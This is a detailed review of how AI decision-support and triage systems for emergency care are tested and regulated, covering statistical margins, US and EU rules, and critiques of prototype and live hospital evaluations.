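Sometimes a hospital wants a system because it saves time, and needs to know only that it does not make care worse. Researchers then choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they would accept, and test whether they can rule out a larger one, because no trial can prove that two options are exactly equal.

Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points and a trial has 2,000 critically ill patients in each group. Nurses under-triage 10% of these patients without the system and 9.5% with it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.3 points better to 1.3 points worse with the system. The worst plausible result is within the margin, so the system passes.

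With 500 patients in each group and the same two rates, the interval would run from 4.2 points better to 3.2 points worse. The system would fail the test despite its lower observed rate, because the trial was too small to rule out that the system was more than 2 points worse. A paper that reported "no significant difference" would be accurate, but readers could mistake that for evidence of safety.

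This trial would need about 3,500 critically ill patients in each group to have an 80% chance of passing when the two options are truly equal. If 5% of arrivals are critically ill, it would need about 141,000 arrivals across both groups.

The margin is a judgment about patients as well as a statistical choice. In a hospital with 1,000 critically ill patients a year, choosing a margin of 2 percentage points means accepting that up to 20 more of them could be under-triaged each year. Researchers must set the margin before seeing the data, because otherwise they could determine the result by their choice of margin. For example, the interval for the Copenhagen alerts ran from 1.6 points worse to 6.8 points better, so the alerts would pass with a margin of 2 points and fail with a margin of 1.

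Current care may not be a good standard either. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that developers often argue that an AI system is no worse than a human or older system that nobody formally certified. If nurses in a crowded department under-triage a quarter of critically ill patients, a system that does no worse than they do may still be unsafe.

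### When a change needs a new test

A hospital may unknowingly be running a different version of its system from the one it tested. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out that many applications depend on another company's language model, which the supplier can update outside the control of the system's owner. The hospital can require the supplier to keep the version fixed and give notice of changes, and can run a small set of stored cases every day to detect unannounced changes.

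The new test should start at the earliest stage that the change could affect.

| Change | Minimum test before use |
|---|---|
| New server, same software | Same output on stored cases, plus a check of speed and outages |
| New recogniser or microphone | Recorded-case test from audio made with the microphone in use, then a short silent trial |
| New language model, instruction or guideline store | Full recorded-case test with enough critically ill patients, then a silent trial |
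| New screen or alert threshold | Simulation with staff, then a new early live evaluation |
| New hospital or patient group | Silent trial on the new patients, then an early live evaluation |

Even a one-sentence change to a model's instructions should be treated like a change of model. In the German triage study by Benning and colleagues, the instructions mattered more than the model's size or design.

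The quickest way to compare two versions is to run both on the same recordings and examine the patients for whom the answer changed. If each version fails 9 of 300 critically ill patients, the new one may still have corrected five of the old failures and failed five other patients, perhaps all with the same condition. Testers should also run the old version twice, because output can vary without any update, as it did in the German study. Otherwise they could mistake that variation for an effect of the update.

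Monitoring can replace some repeated testing after small changes. Data on outages, delays, missing readings and the share of patients at each triage level build up quickly, so a sudden shift shows up within days. Rare harms take longer to detect. Suppose a department has 50 critically ill patients a month and an update doubles under-triage among them from 5% to 10%. The expected count rises from 2.5 to 5 a month, but a count of five or more would occur by chance in about one month in nine even without the update. Staff might need several months to be sure, and patients would be at risk in the meantime. Monitoring also cannot show what would have happened without the system, so it can't replace a comparative trial.

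### What US rules require

Under US law, some decision-support software is not a medical device and so escapes device regulation. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the Food and Drug Administration issued on 29 January 2026, gives the agency's interpretation of the four criteria. It is guidance and not binding. To fall outside the device rules, software must:

1. not analyse medical images or signals from the body;
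2. work with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and single test results;
3. support a health professional's decision without directing it;
4. let the professional review the basis for its advice, so as not to rely mainly on the software.

Most emergency decision support will fail the fourth criterion. The FDA says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet it, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. The agency adds that urgency makes people more likely to over-rely on automated suggestions. Its examples of devices include alerts for stroke or sepsis, software that uses ECG reports and blood tests to identify a possible heart attack, and software that decides whether to transfer a stroke patient. The microphone pipeline, which outputs "possible heart attack, ECG now", would almost certainly be a device, even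 though a nurse makes the decision.

The line is less clear for routine triage. The FDA has not defined "time critical", according to *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington. Models that take audio directly may also fail the first criterion, since the FDA treats software as a device if it diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of coughs or recited sentences.

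The FDA guidance mainly covers which software counts as a device, and most of its advice on evidence concerns software that does not. For that software, the FDA recommends describing the data and clinical studies behind the algorithm, so that professionals can judge how it would perform on their own patients. The output should also flag missing or corrupted inputs. The guidance does not specify a number of patients or call for a test of the whole pipeline.

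The evidence needed for software regulated as a device depends on the product and its route to market. On 7 January 2026 the FDA withdrew its general guidance on the clinical evaluation of such software, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's article *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The agency's decision-support guidance, issued three weeks later, still lists the withdrawn document among existing policies.

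Under US law, if a product contains both device and non-device software functions, the FDA regulates only the device functions, though it may consider how the others affect them. Software that transcribes speech for the patient's notes could therefore fall outside FDA regulation. If the triage advice uses the same transcript, the FDA can examine how transcription errors affect the advice, but the guidance does not specify how developers should test for this.

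### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for high-risk systems, including those that evaluate and classify emergency calls, those that dispatch emergency services, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" (list reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, now in force, amended the Act and changed the dates. According to *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, duties for the listed uses start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices start in August 2028.

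Under the European Commission's draft guidelines for applying the list, a system that uses live speech recognition to help a call-taker classify a call is high-risk. So is software that sets the priority of patients in an emergency department, even if it makes no diagnosis. A tool that only transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords is not high-risk, because it does not evaluate the call.

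The draft nevertheless treats a combined system as a whole. According to another law firm's analysis, Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), one module with a listed use makes the entire system high-risk. The rules would then cover both the recogniser in the microphone pipeline and the language model. A hospital that buys a transcription tool separately and connects it to a triage model may take on a developer's duties for the combined system.

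The guidelines are not binding. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026. *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year.

Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, against measures and thresholds set in advance to suit its purpose. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system and stay aware of the risk of relying on it too much. Providers must also monitor the system in use, and Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. None of these articles specifies a minimum number of patients or requires a comparative trial. For emergency triage, providers assess their own compliance unless the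 software is also a medical device.

Many triage tools will be medical devices, and Osborne Clarke explains that these must meet both the AI Act and the EU's Medical Device Regulation. All but the lowest-risk devices need review by an independent body. The Medical Device Regulation already applies, and it is the main source of clinical evidence requirements for these tools in the EU until the AI Act's duties begin. A tool that only orders the queue, without any clinical assessment, may fall outside the Medical Device Regulation and have no equivalent duty to produce evidence before December 2027.

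## How do papers on prototype emergency assistants test the whole system?

Most of these papers test the software from input to output, but on typed, staged or simulated cases instead of live patients. Three of the six prototypes below ran from speech to a finished output, and clinicians used the output of two of those in simulations. No team asked clinicians how badly a patient could be hurt if staff followed the advice.

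### Speech-driven assistants for ambulance crews

EMSAssist (2023) and CognitiveEMS, the 2024 prototype by Weerasinghe and colleagues, both run on smart glasses, transcribe a responder's description of the symptoms, and suggest a protocol. EMSAssist's developers trained its speech recogniser only on recordings of symptom descriptions. Jin and colleagues later tested that recogniser and 11 others for TeleEMS, their newer system. EMSAssist's recogniser made far fewer errors on the symptoms than on the rest of the conversation. Some of the others had a low overall word error rate but still transcribed symptoms incorrectly.

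TeleEMS works during the emergency call, before the ambulance arrives. A bystander's phone streams sound and video to a server, which extracts the symptoms from the speech and estimates heart rate from the patient's face. A final model combines the two and suggests a protocol, a drug and its amount, and a procedure.

To choose a speech recogniser, the team wrote 40 short conversations, each built around two symptoms from a real ambulance record. Four volunteers read them aloud into three microphones, giving 480 recordings. The small and medium versions of Whisper had the lowest error rates.

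The next part, EMSLlama, is a small language model that the team trained to correct misheard symptoms, such as "shown up of breath" for "shortness of breath". On transcripts from Whisper-medium, it matched the original symptoms exactly in 89% of cases, compared with 57% for GPT-4o. The 89% is probably too high, because the misheard phrases in its training data appear to come from the same 480 recordings as the test. GPT-4o also had a harder task, because its prompt contained about 40 conversations at once.

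EMSLlama's lead disappeared when the team used the transcripts to generate protocol suggestions. The table shows how often the suggested protocol matched the one in the ambulance record when the system had only audio as input.

| Text given to the final model | First suggestion matched | One of the top three matched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript | 61% | 73% |
| Symptoms extracted by GPT-4o | 68% | 88% |
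| Symptoms extracted by EMSLlama | 66% | 89% |
| Correct symptoms | 67% | 90% |

With only 42 cases, each case is worth 2.4 points, so the last three rows are effectively equal. GPT-4o probably lost marks on the component test for harmless rewording, such as "difficulty breathing" for "shortness of breath". EMSLlama's 32-point lead on that test did not make the advice more accurate, but EMSLlama may still be the better choice because it runs without an internet connection and gives the same answer each time.

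The last row also shows that the main weakness is the final model, whose first suggestion was wrong for a third of cases even with perfect symptoms. Better speech recognition would not fix that, but getting more than two symptoms from the caller might help.

With sound and video together, the first protocol matched in 71% of 42 cases (95% confidence interval about 56% to 83%), and the first drug matched in 50%. The correlation between suggested and recorded drug amounts was 0.27, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relationship, so the suggested amounts would be unsafe to follow. For procedures, the F1 score was 0.72 when every procedure carried out counted equally but 0.14 when every type of procedure counted equally, which means the model did well on common procedures and badly on rare ones.

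Each of the 42 cases combines one person's illness, a second person's face and a third person's voice. The faces come from a public video dataset, not from emergencies. For each face, the team found the ambulance record with the most similar heart-rate pattern and wrote a conversation based on that patient's symptoms.

This test could not reveal a fault in the heart-rate software, which reports the strongest signal between 45 and 150 beats per minute. As the paper describes it, the software would report a heart rate in that range even for a patient in cardiac arrest. The evaluation also measures accuracy but not delay, and no clinician judged or used the suggestions.

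### Smart glasses in a simulated emergency

*A Smart-Glasses for Emergency Medical Services via Multimodal Multitask Learning* (Jin, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2025) presents EMSGlass, from the same group at Texas A&M University. The glasses use speech, vital signs and pictures of the scene to suggest a protocol, a drug and an amount. They can also read a medicine bottle's label to calculate the volume to give.

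The team tested almost every part separately. Five people read 50 symptom descriptions aloud into a desk microphone and the glasses. For one speaker recorded on the glasses, the team's own version of Whisper-medium had a word error rate of 5.6%. The much smaller Whisper-tiny had an error rate of 31.5% on the glasses but 13.9% on the desk microphone, for speech recorded at the same time. The glasses' microphone cuts off high frequencies, so a recogniser's score on good recordings would not have predicted its score on the device.

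Even the 5.6% describes people reading prepared text, whereas the best recogniser on the acted emergencies in *EgoEMS* had 31%.

When the team tested the system from speech to protocol suggestion, its first suggestion was right 76% of the time with the correct text and 73% to 74% of the time with speech recognition transcripts. They concluded that adding speech recognition did not harm the result. That conclusion is fair for short, clearly read lists of symptoms, but a crew's microphone would also pick up questions, instructions and bystanders.

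The same test gave identical figures, to two decimal places, with the true scene information, the smallest object detector and the largest one. The detectors either made no errors on these cases or made none that affected the advice, so the test cannot help a developer choose between them.

The speed and accuracy figures also come from different versions of the system. The team reports that reusing earlier results made the software 1.9 to 11.7 times faster, but measured this with Whisper-tiny. The accuracy figures come from Whisper-small and Whisper-medium, which are too large for the glasses' memory and must run on a computer in a colleague's backpack. If that computer fails, the software is designed to continue on the glasses with a smaller, less accurate recogniser. The paper does not report how accurate the advice is then.

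Unlike TeleEMS, EMSGlass had people use the whole system. Six emergency medical technicians wore the glasses in a staged emergency, chose a protocol and prescribed medication, then rated 15 statements from 1 to 5. The statement that the glasses had read the medicine's name correctly scored 5.0, the statement that the final recommendations were correct scored 4.17, and the statement that the design matched what the technicians would expect in real work scored 3.5.

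Jin and colleagues state in their abstract that the study demonstrates faster decisions, but their evidence is ratings and interviews. They do not compare the technicians' speed or choices with and without the glasses. In the interviews, the technicians mentioned occasional mismatched recommendations, but the paper does not report what they did when they saw one, which would have been the most useful result of the study.

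The paper reports that one participant warned of a large gap between the staged room and real work in rain, in poor light or on a trail, where the glasses could fall off. Others noted that drugs and protocols vary by region and that crews choose medication from written protocols, not from what they see at the scene.

### A call centre with simulated callers

In *DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), language models play both the caller and the dispatcher and communicate in text. At each turn, a classifier assigns the call to one of 32 complaints, and the dispatcher model receives the matching protocol. The paper presents the system as useful now for training dispatchers and testing protocols, and later as a foundation for real-time decision support.

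Four physicians each rated a share of 100 generated calls. All four rated the same 20 and agreed well on them. The dispatcher contacted the right other services in 94% of calls, told the caller to ring back if necessary in 97%, and gave advice in 91% of the calls that needed it.

The questionnaire covered whether the dispatcher gave advice, whether the advice was sufficient and helpful, and the number and relevance of the questions. It did not cover whether the advice was dangerous, whether the dispatcher had identified the right complaint, or whether help would have come soon enough. A dispatcher who gave fluent instructions for the wrong emergency could score well on several items.

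The simulated callers probably made the task easier. Li and colleagues gave the caller and dispatcher models the same medical facts, and used the same five real call transcripts to shape how each one talked. Because the caller model draws on those shared facts, it is likely to describe an illness in the terms the dispatcher's protocols expect. The callers' stories also came from records of intensive care patients, so few can have been about someone with nothing seriously wrong.

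Li and colleagues report an average response time of 1.8 seconds for life-threatening calls, but they calculated it from the number of utterances and say it is not a real delay. They acknowledge that the test had no background noise, could not reproduce extreme distress, and used no professional dispatchers as raters. They also describe failures in which the dispatcher asked too many questions or settled on the wrong complaint too early.

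### Two hospital prototypes from 2024

In *Development of a Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Clinical Decision Support System*, Han and Choi (2024) had four copies of Llama 3 play an emergency physician, a pharmacist, a triage nurse and the doctor in charge. They tested the system on 43 simulated text cases. One emergency physician set the correct triage level for each case and also graded the output.

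Of the system's 42 triage levels, 30 (71%) matched the physician's. The system never used level 4 and rated all seven patients in that level as more urgent than they were. It matched the physician on all three patients in the most urgent level, but with so few patients the true failure rate could still be as high as 63%. A single copy of the model matched on only 15 of 42 and gave no level for five patients, one of them in the most urgent level.

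Triage should come first, but here the triage model chose a level after receiving the physician model's diagnosis and treatment plan, which a nurse triaging an arriving patient would not have.

The physician's grades for treatment were much higher, with full marks for immediate action, medication, tests, consultations and monitoring in all 43 cases. Yet the paper reports that the system sometimes recommended drugs that were rarely used or prohibitively expensive, so a grade of "accurate" for medication did not mean that a hospital could follow the recommendation.

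Han and Choi admit that their cases were more complete than real ones and that they did not fully test the system on incomplete or inconsistent information. They suggest adding speech recognition so the system could interpret emergency calls, which would introduce such information.

The second prototype, MedWrite, writes letters instead of giving clinical advice. In *AI-Managed Emergency Documentation with a Pretrained Model*, Menzies, Kirwan and Albarqawi (2024) asked 19 physicians with emergency experience to write discharge letters from fictional records. Each physician typed one letter, edited one that MedWrite had written from text, and edited one that it had written from their dictation.

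| Method | Average time | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | 197 seconds | 86 to 355 |
| Software, from text | 95 seconds | 34 to 147 |
| Software, from dictation | 138 seconds | 86 to 208 |

The dictated version is a complete pipeline, from a doctor's voice to a letter that the doctor has corrected. The paper reports that this version saves 37% of the time, but the averages give 30%. The record for the dictation task was also deliberately shorter than the others, so even the 30% is uncertain.

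No independent reviewer checked the letters. The physicians edited each one until it met their usual standard, and the paper concludes that the software kept "comparable levels of content" without measuring content. Less editing time is an advantage only if the letters are correct. Doctors overlooked almost half the errors in the discharge trial that Yesil summarised, and missing errors would shorten the measured editing time.

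Menzies and colleagues state that the study was small, simulated and unblinded, and that two of the authors ran the sessions. Both work for MedWrite.

### Decision2Care and 546 stored admissions

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test. At each step, its system, Decision2Care, gives a probability to every option on a list, such as tests to order or diagnoses to record. Fixed rules turn the probabilities into an action, and the system writes no text. Reviewers can then see which options it considered and which result changed its assessment.

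The team tested its prototype on records of 546 emergency admissions to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, covering 12 diseases. They excluded patients whose history already revealed the diagnosis. The system matched the recorded diagnosis in 86.5% of cases, in a median of 2.2 seconds. An earlier type of system, in which a language model writes out its reasoning, scored 86.1% to 91.7% but took more than 90 seconds.

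The average conceals large differences between diseases.

| Disease | Admissions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 148 | 99.9% |
| Inflamed gallbladder | 129 | 77.7% |
| Pneumonia | 21 | 45.7% |
| Blood clot in the lung | 15 | 92.0% |
| Heart attack | 13 | 69.2% |
| Meningitis | 9 | 100% |
| Bleed around the brain | 7 | 42.9% |

Appendicitis and gallbladder inflammation make up just over half of the cases. If all 12 diseases counted equally, accuracy would be about 79%. Heart attacks and bleeds around the brain account for only 20 patients, so a system that missed all of them would still score about 84%. The comparison systems also did badly on bleeds around the brain (23% to 40%), so those seven cases may have been hard.

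Every patient in the test had been admitted with one of the 12 diseases, but an emergency department also has to recognise people who can go home. The system could obtain only results that the original doctors had ordered, and it received them immediately. The 2.2 seconds is computing time and excludes the wait for a scan.

Unlike the other teams, Bao and colleagues tested their system on bad input. Without the patient's history, accuracy fell to 59.4%. When they replaced the decisive test results with normal findings, it fell to 22.2%. The system was then confident in only 4.2% of its diagnoses, compared with about half on complete records, and only three or four patients per run had a confident wrong diagnosis. This is good evidence that staff can use the confidence score to detect missing or contradictory results, though a misheard word in an otherwise consistent history might not lower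 the score.

When given complete records, the system was confident and wrong in four of the 546 cases. The team traced each of these errors to a single imaging report, the kind of search for a faulty input that an audit trail makes possible.

The comparison with three intensive care clinicians tested predictions of death, not diagnosis. The clinicians and the system each estimated the risk for 72 patients, and the team deliberately included many cases that the system had got wrong. After correction for that selection, the system had a 0.90 chance of ranking a patient who died within 30 days above one who survived, compared with 0.88 to 0.93 for the clinicians. The clinicians had every record, while the system had read about half of them.

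The clinicians also rated the system's predictions at least defensible in 182 of 216 reviews (84%), but this share does not measure accuracy. The system's prediction of death within 90 days was wrong for 33 of the 72 patients. Each patient had three reviews, so these 33 account for 99. Even if all 34 unfavourable ratings were among those 99, clinicians still rated the wrong prediction defensible in at least 65. They often made the same mistake themselves, as at least two of the three were also wrong about 20 of the 33 patients.

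In the hospital's first-day records, 81.4% of drug decisions followed guidelines, compared with 88.2% of the system's. The team scored treatment only for patients the system had diagnosed correctly, excluding the 71 it had misdiagnosed, who were the most likely to receive harmful treatment.

Bao and colleagues describe the study as retrospective and call for prospective studies of how clinicians would use the system and whether patients would benefit.

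### Gaps the papers share

| System | Parts tested alone | Full chain run | Input | Judge | Clinician acted on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleEMS, Jin and colleagues | Recogniser, symptom extraction, final model | Software only | 42 composite cases with sound and video | Ambulance records | No |
| EMSGlass, Jin and colleagues | Recogniser, object detector, label reader, recommendation model, speed | Yes, in a simulation | Symptoms read aloud; one staged emergency | Ambulance records; six technicians who used it | Yes, in a simulation |
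| DispatchMAS, Li and colleagues | None, apart from automatic scores for tone and readability | Text only | 100 generated calls | Four physicians | No |
| Korean triage system, Han and Choi | None; compared with a single model | Text only | 43 simulated cases | One emergency physician | No |
| MedWrite, Menzies and colleagues | None reported | Yes, in a simulation | Fictional records, typed or dictated | The 19 physicians who used it | Yes, by editing letters |
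| Decision2Care, Bao and colleagues | Diagnosis, treatment and prediction of death, each scored separately | Software only, from text | 546 stored admissions | Recorded diagnoses and guidelines; three clinicians for predictions of death | No |

When the voice, face and illness in a test case come from different people, the case loses any link between how ill a patient is and how hard that patient is to hear or film. In TeleEMS, a healthy volunteer reads every script, so the sickest patients cannot cause several stages to fail at once. Running the whole system on such cases helps find software faults but misses these simultaneous failures, which matter most.

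DispatchMAS, the Korean system and Decision2Care all start from text that a model or a member of staff has already organized, rather than from audio. This matches Decision2Care's intended use, since it works from hospital records. The other two papers discuss future use on emergency calls, but their results provide little evidence of how the systems would perform on a noisy line.

The raters judged whether advice was helpful, accurate, correct or defensible, or edited it until they were satisfied. These judgments depend on how plausible the output looks to someone who may not know what was wrong with the patient. None of them measures how much harm the advice could do, which Chen and colleagues scored separately at every step.

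The Korean test included too few of the sickest patients, with only three in the most urgent level. TeleEMS and EMSGlass report protocol accuracy across all cases without separating the critical ones. No team set a maximum acceptable rate of dangerous errors before its test, so no result could have counted as a failure.

Most of the papers state their main limitations, but the abstracts do not always reflect them. The body of the TeleEMS paper calls its 42 cases a limited sample, while the abstract says the system enables "reliable pre-arrival intervention recommendations".

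## What have evaluations of live systems in emergency departments shown?

Studies of live systems show that emergency staff will use AI decision support and that it can speed up some of their work, but provide little evidence that it improves patient outcomes. In three American departments, stays were about 16 minutes shorter after nurses began receiving AI triage advice. In an Israeli hospital, reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled suggestions appropriate, but stays were no shorter, and doctors' use of the software fell by more than half in four weeks. A Turkish study reported far fewer deaths with AI triage, but its figures are too inconsistent for that result to be reliable.

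### Scores before and after going live

*Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) reviews 23 studies published between January 2015 and February 2025. Twenty of these evaluated a system. Eight included a live or prospective test, meaning one on patients as they arrived, and seven used only past records. Most took place at a single site, and only 16% tested a model outside the place where it was developed.

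Eight studies reported the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A model for predicting severe COVID-19 in 12 hospitals scored 0.87 in a test on patients from a different period and 0.85 in real time. Another study had two pairs of AUROCs, 0.91 and 0.85, and 0.89 and 0.80. The review's table does not label the pairs, but they are probably results from before and after the system went live.

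A fall from 0.89 to 0.80 means that the share of patient pairs the model ranks in the wrong order rises from 11% to 20%. Performance fell in all three comparisons, but three are too few to estimate a typical loss.

AUROC also doesn't show how a model performs at the threshold a hospital chooses. One Australian model for predicting psychiatric admission had an AUROC of 0.717. Its developers favoured a threshold with few false alarms, which gave a specificity of 98.1% but a sensitivity of only 10.8%, so the model missed about nine in ten of the patients it was meant to identify. Another model predicted admission from triage notes. Saleem and colleagues describe the patients it rated low risk as ones a hospital could safely divert elsewhere, but while 89% of them went home, the other 11% needed a bed.

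Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view from 27 studies of AI triage and remote triage in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*. Four studies of critical illness in adults had a combined AUROC of 0.874, and a new department could expect a value between about 0.80 and 0.92. The team projected that such scores might mean 12 to 38 fewer missed cases of critical illness and 45 to 120 more false escalations per 10,000 visits. They state that good discrimination does not establish better outcomes for patients.

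None of the 23 studies in the review by Saleem and colleagues used a generative language model. The reviewers did not formally assess the risk of bias, so the eight live or prospective studies may not be of good quality.

Aykut and colleagues reviewed 91 papers on language models published in emergency medicine journals between January 2020 and April 2025, 60 of them original studies. Only about a third fully disclosed the instructions given to the model. Many did not fully identify the model's version, so a hospital cannot tell whether their results apply to the model it is about to buy. Researchers used invented or examination-style cases more often than real patients' data. They seldom checked whether a model's stated probabilities were accurate, or whether it improved on a simple clinical score. The review covers only journals that the Web of Science index classifies as emergency medicine,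 so it leaves out work in general medical and computing journals, which may be more rigorous.

### Voice entry at the triage desk

A Korean system tested in 2022 by Cho and colleagues covers the first part of the microphone pipeline, using speech recognition and language processing to turn the triage nurse's speech into a record. The researchers compared voice entry with manual entry in a working department, where 19 nurses carried out 1,063 triage tasks, according to the summary in *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (Abdalhalim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025).

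Voice entry was 19% faster and captured the main complaint and past medical history better, but it was less accurate for categorical fields, which have a fixed set of possible answers. The time saving is plausible, but with about 56 tasks per nurse and a correlation of 0.05 between tasks by the same nurse, the 1,063 tasks provide only as much statistical information as about 280 independent ones.

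For a pipeline, the pattern of errors matters more than the average. A nurse reading a chart can make sense of an odd phrase in a free-text field, but a triage model typically relies on categorical fields such as sex and how the patient arrived. If a hospital connected this voice system to such a model, some of the errors could fall on the inputs the model uses. Cho and colleagues did not test that connection, because their system only produces the record and gives no advice.

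Taking part in a study is weak evidence that nurses accept a system, as the later fall in use at the Israeli hospital shows. Abdalhalim and colleagues, however, interpret the nurses' participation as a sign of acceptance.

Their review also shows how second-hand figures can mislead. Its abstract reports that machine learning reduced triage errors by 0.3% to 8.9%. According to the review's table, the lower figure comes from a Chinese model that reduced triage errors from 1.2% to 0.9% of patients. The higher figure is the share of 378 patients in Germany whom a symptom-checking app under-triaged, so it measures errors the app made, not errors it prevented.

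### Triage advice in three American departments

Taylor and colleagues studied a tool that nurses used in routine care at three emergency departments in one American health system. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026) describe the tool and summarise the earlier results in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, an economic analysis of the same departments.

The software takes what the nurse has already entered: age, sex, how the patient arrived, vital signs, main complaint and existing medical problems. A model fitted to each site then predicts the risk of three outcomes:

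- critical care, meaning death in hospital or admission to intensive care;
- emergency surgery within 12 hours of the decision to admit or discharge;
- admission to hospital.

The system recommends level 1 or 2 for patients at high risk of needing critical care or surgery. For everyone else, it chooses between levels 3, 4 and 5 based on the risk of admission. The recommendation appears within seconds with a short written explanation, and the nurse can accept or overrule it.

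The departments started using the tool on different dates between May 2021 and April 2023. The researchers compared the 180 days before each department's start date with the 180 days after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits in the triage comparison | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median length of stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

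The top row of percentages follows from the other two. Many more patients were assigned to the low-urgency levels, where departments can often treat them quickly without a bed. After adjusting for other differences between the periods, Levin and colleagues attribute 15.6 of the 19 minutes to the tool.

This is the largest live evaluation described here of the whole chain from entered data to patient flow, including nurses' freedom to disagree with the tool. Its weakness is that it compares two consecutive 180-day periods, which cover different halves of the year and fell during and after the pandemic, when the number and kind of patients changed. The tool was introduced on three different dates, which makes it less likely that a single event explains the whole change, but the evaluation had no comparison group of departments without the tool over the same months.

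The rise in visits is one sign that something else was happening. The departments handled 9.6% more patients without adding staff or space. If total hours of care stayed constant, a 5% shorter stay would make room for only about 5% more. Levin and colleagues still base their financial estimate on the whole increase. They calculate that operating margin rose by $12.6 million if most of the departments' costs are fixed, and by $0.9 million if the cost per visit is constant. Some of the authors work for the tool's vendor.

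Moving patients to lower levels improves triage only if those patients could safely wait. The economic paper does not show how many patients placed in levels 4 and 5 before and after the change later needed intensive care, or how often nurses followed wrong recommendations. Its figures are therefore stronger evidence about flow than about safety.

Nurses' judgment may add little to a model's predictions of which emergency patients will need admission. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*, researchers compared a model's predictions with those of more than 500 nurses on nearly 50,000 visits to seven New York hospitals over two months. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not significantly improve accuracy. The comparison measured prediction, so it does not show whether earlier warning of an admission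 changed patients' care.

### SHAKED and the doctors who stopped opening it

SHAKED, whose early live evaluation was published in *Nature Medicine*, is closer to the language-model pipelines that developers now propose. It combines several LLMs and runs at Rambam, a hospital in Haifa. Hadar (2026), in *משבץ מדומה לחשד להתעללות*, a Hebrew article for the news site ynet, reports that the software brings together a patient's history and laboratory results, compares the patient with similar cases, and helps prioritize scans. It also alerts doctors on their screens to patients who may soon deteriorate, including some who seemed stable at triage. Its developer, the neurologist Shahar Shelly, gives the example of a young woman who appeared to be having a stroke, in whose case the software pointed to inflamed gums.

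*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results of a study that followed 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel emergency units, one with access to SHAKED and one without.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Sampled outputs that expert reviewers judged appropriate | 99 of 100 |
| Adverse events detected | 0 |
| Average length of stay | 4.9 hours in both units (P = .99) |
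| Time to complete a consultation | 9.4 minutes shorter with SHAKED (P = .077) |
| Use of the software | Fell from 68% to 30% |

Syfrah (2025) reproduces a trial registration that probably covers this work. The registration lists Shelly as principal investigator and describes an LLM decision-support system in two wings of Rambam's emergency department, but does not use the name SHAKED. It classes the study as an observational cohort without random sampling, so the two wings may have differed in their patients or doctors, and any such difference would be mixed up with the software's effect. The planned main outcome, length of stay, did not change.

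Reviewers in Yesil judged 99 of 100 outputs appropriate. The true rate of inappropriate outputs could still be about 5%, and that limit holds only if the 100 outputs were a random sample. Yesil does not describe how the researchers chose the outputs, what information the reviewers had, or what counted as "appropriate". If five of the 100 outputs concerned critically ill patients and all five were appropriate, the failure rate for such patients could still be as high as 45%.

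How much zero adverse events can rule out depends on how many patients the software could have harmed. Yesil gives the total number of patients in both units but not the number in the unit with SHAKED, so the lower rows of the table rest on assumptions.

| Patients counted | Number | Highest harm rate compatible with no events |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in both units | 1,138 | 0.3% |
| The unit with SHAKED, if it had half the patients | 569 | 0.5% |
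| Those for whom a doctor opened it, if that was 49% of them | about 280 | 1.1% |
| The critically ill among those, if they were 5% | about 14 | 19% |

The 49% is the midpoint between 68% and 30%, taking "use" to mean the share of patients for whom a doctor opened the software. The first row has the most impressive result but is the least relevant, because SHAKED could not harm patients in the unit that did not have it.

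A count of zero also depends on how thoroughly people looked. Some emergency patients deteriorate or return with a missed diagnosis whatever software their doctors use, so it would be surprising if none of the 1,138 patients did. The figure more likely refers to harm that the researchers linked to SHAKED. That link is hard to judge when a doctor partly agrees with a suggestion and then does something else.

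The unchanged length of stay is also weak evidence that SHAKED had no effect on it. Stays vary widely between patients. If they varied as much at Rambam as in the three American departments, comparing two groups of 569 patients would give a margin of error of about half an hour either way. The study would then probably have missed a reduction as large as the one the American triage tool appeared to produce. The P value for consultations implies a rough 95% confidence interval from 20 minutes shorter to 1 minute longer.

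In Hadar's article, published in July 2026, Shelly credits the software with cutting an hour from the time to admission and 25 minutes from specialist consultations. The one-hour reduction does not directly contradict the trial, because it applies only to admitted patients, a minority of arrivals in most departments. The 25-minute reduction is outside the trial's rough interval. The article does not explain how the hospital measured either figure or what it compared them with, so the controlled results deserve more weight.

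The clearest finding was that each extra hour on shift lowered the odds that a doctor would open SHAKED by 28% (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). A doctor with an even chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 21% chance after four hours and 7% after eight. The odds of doctors using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

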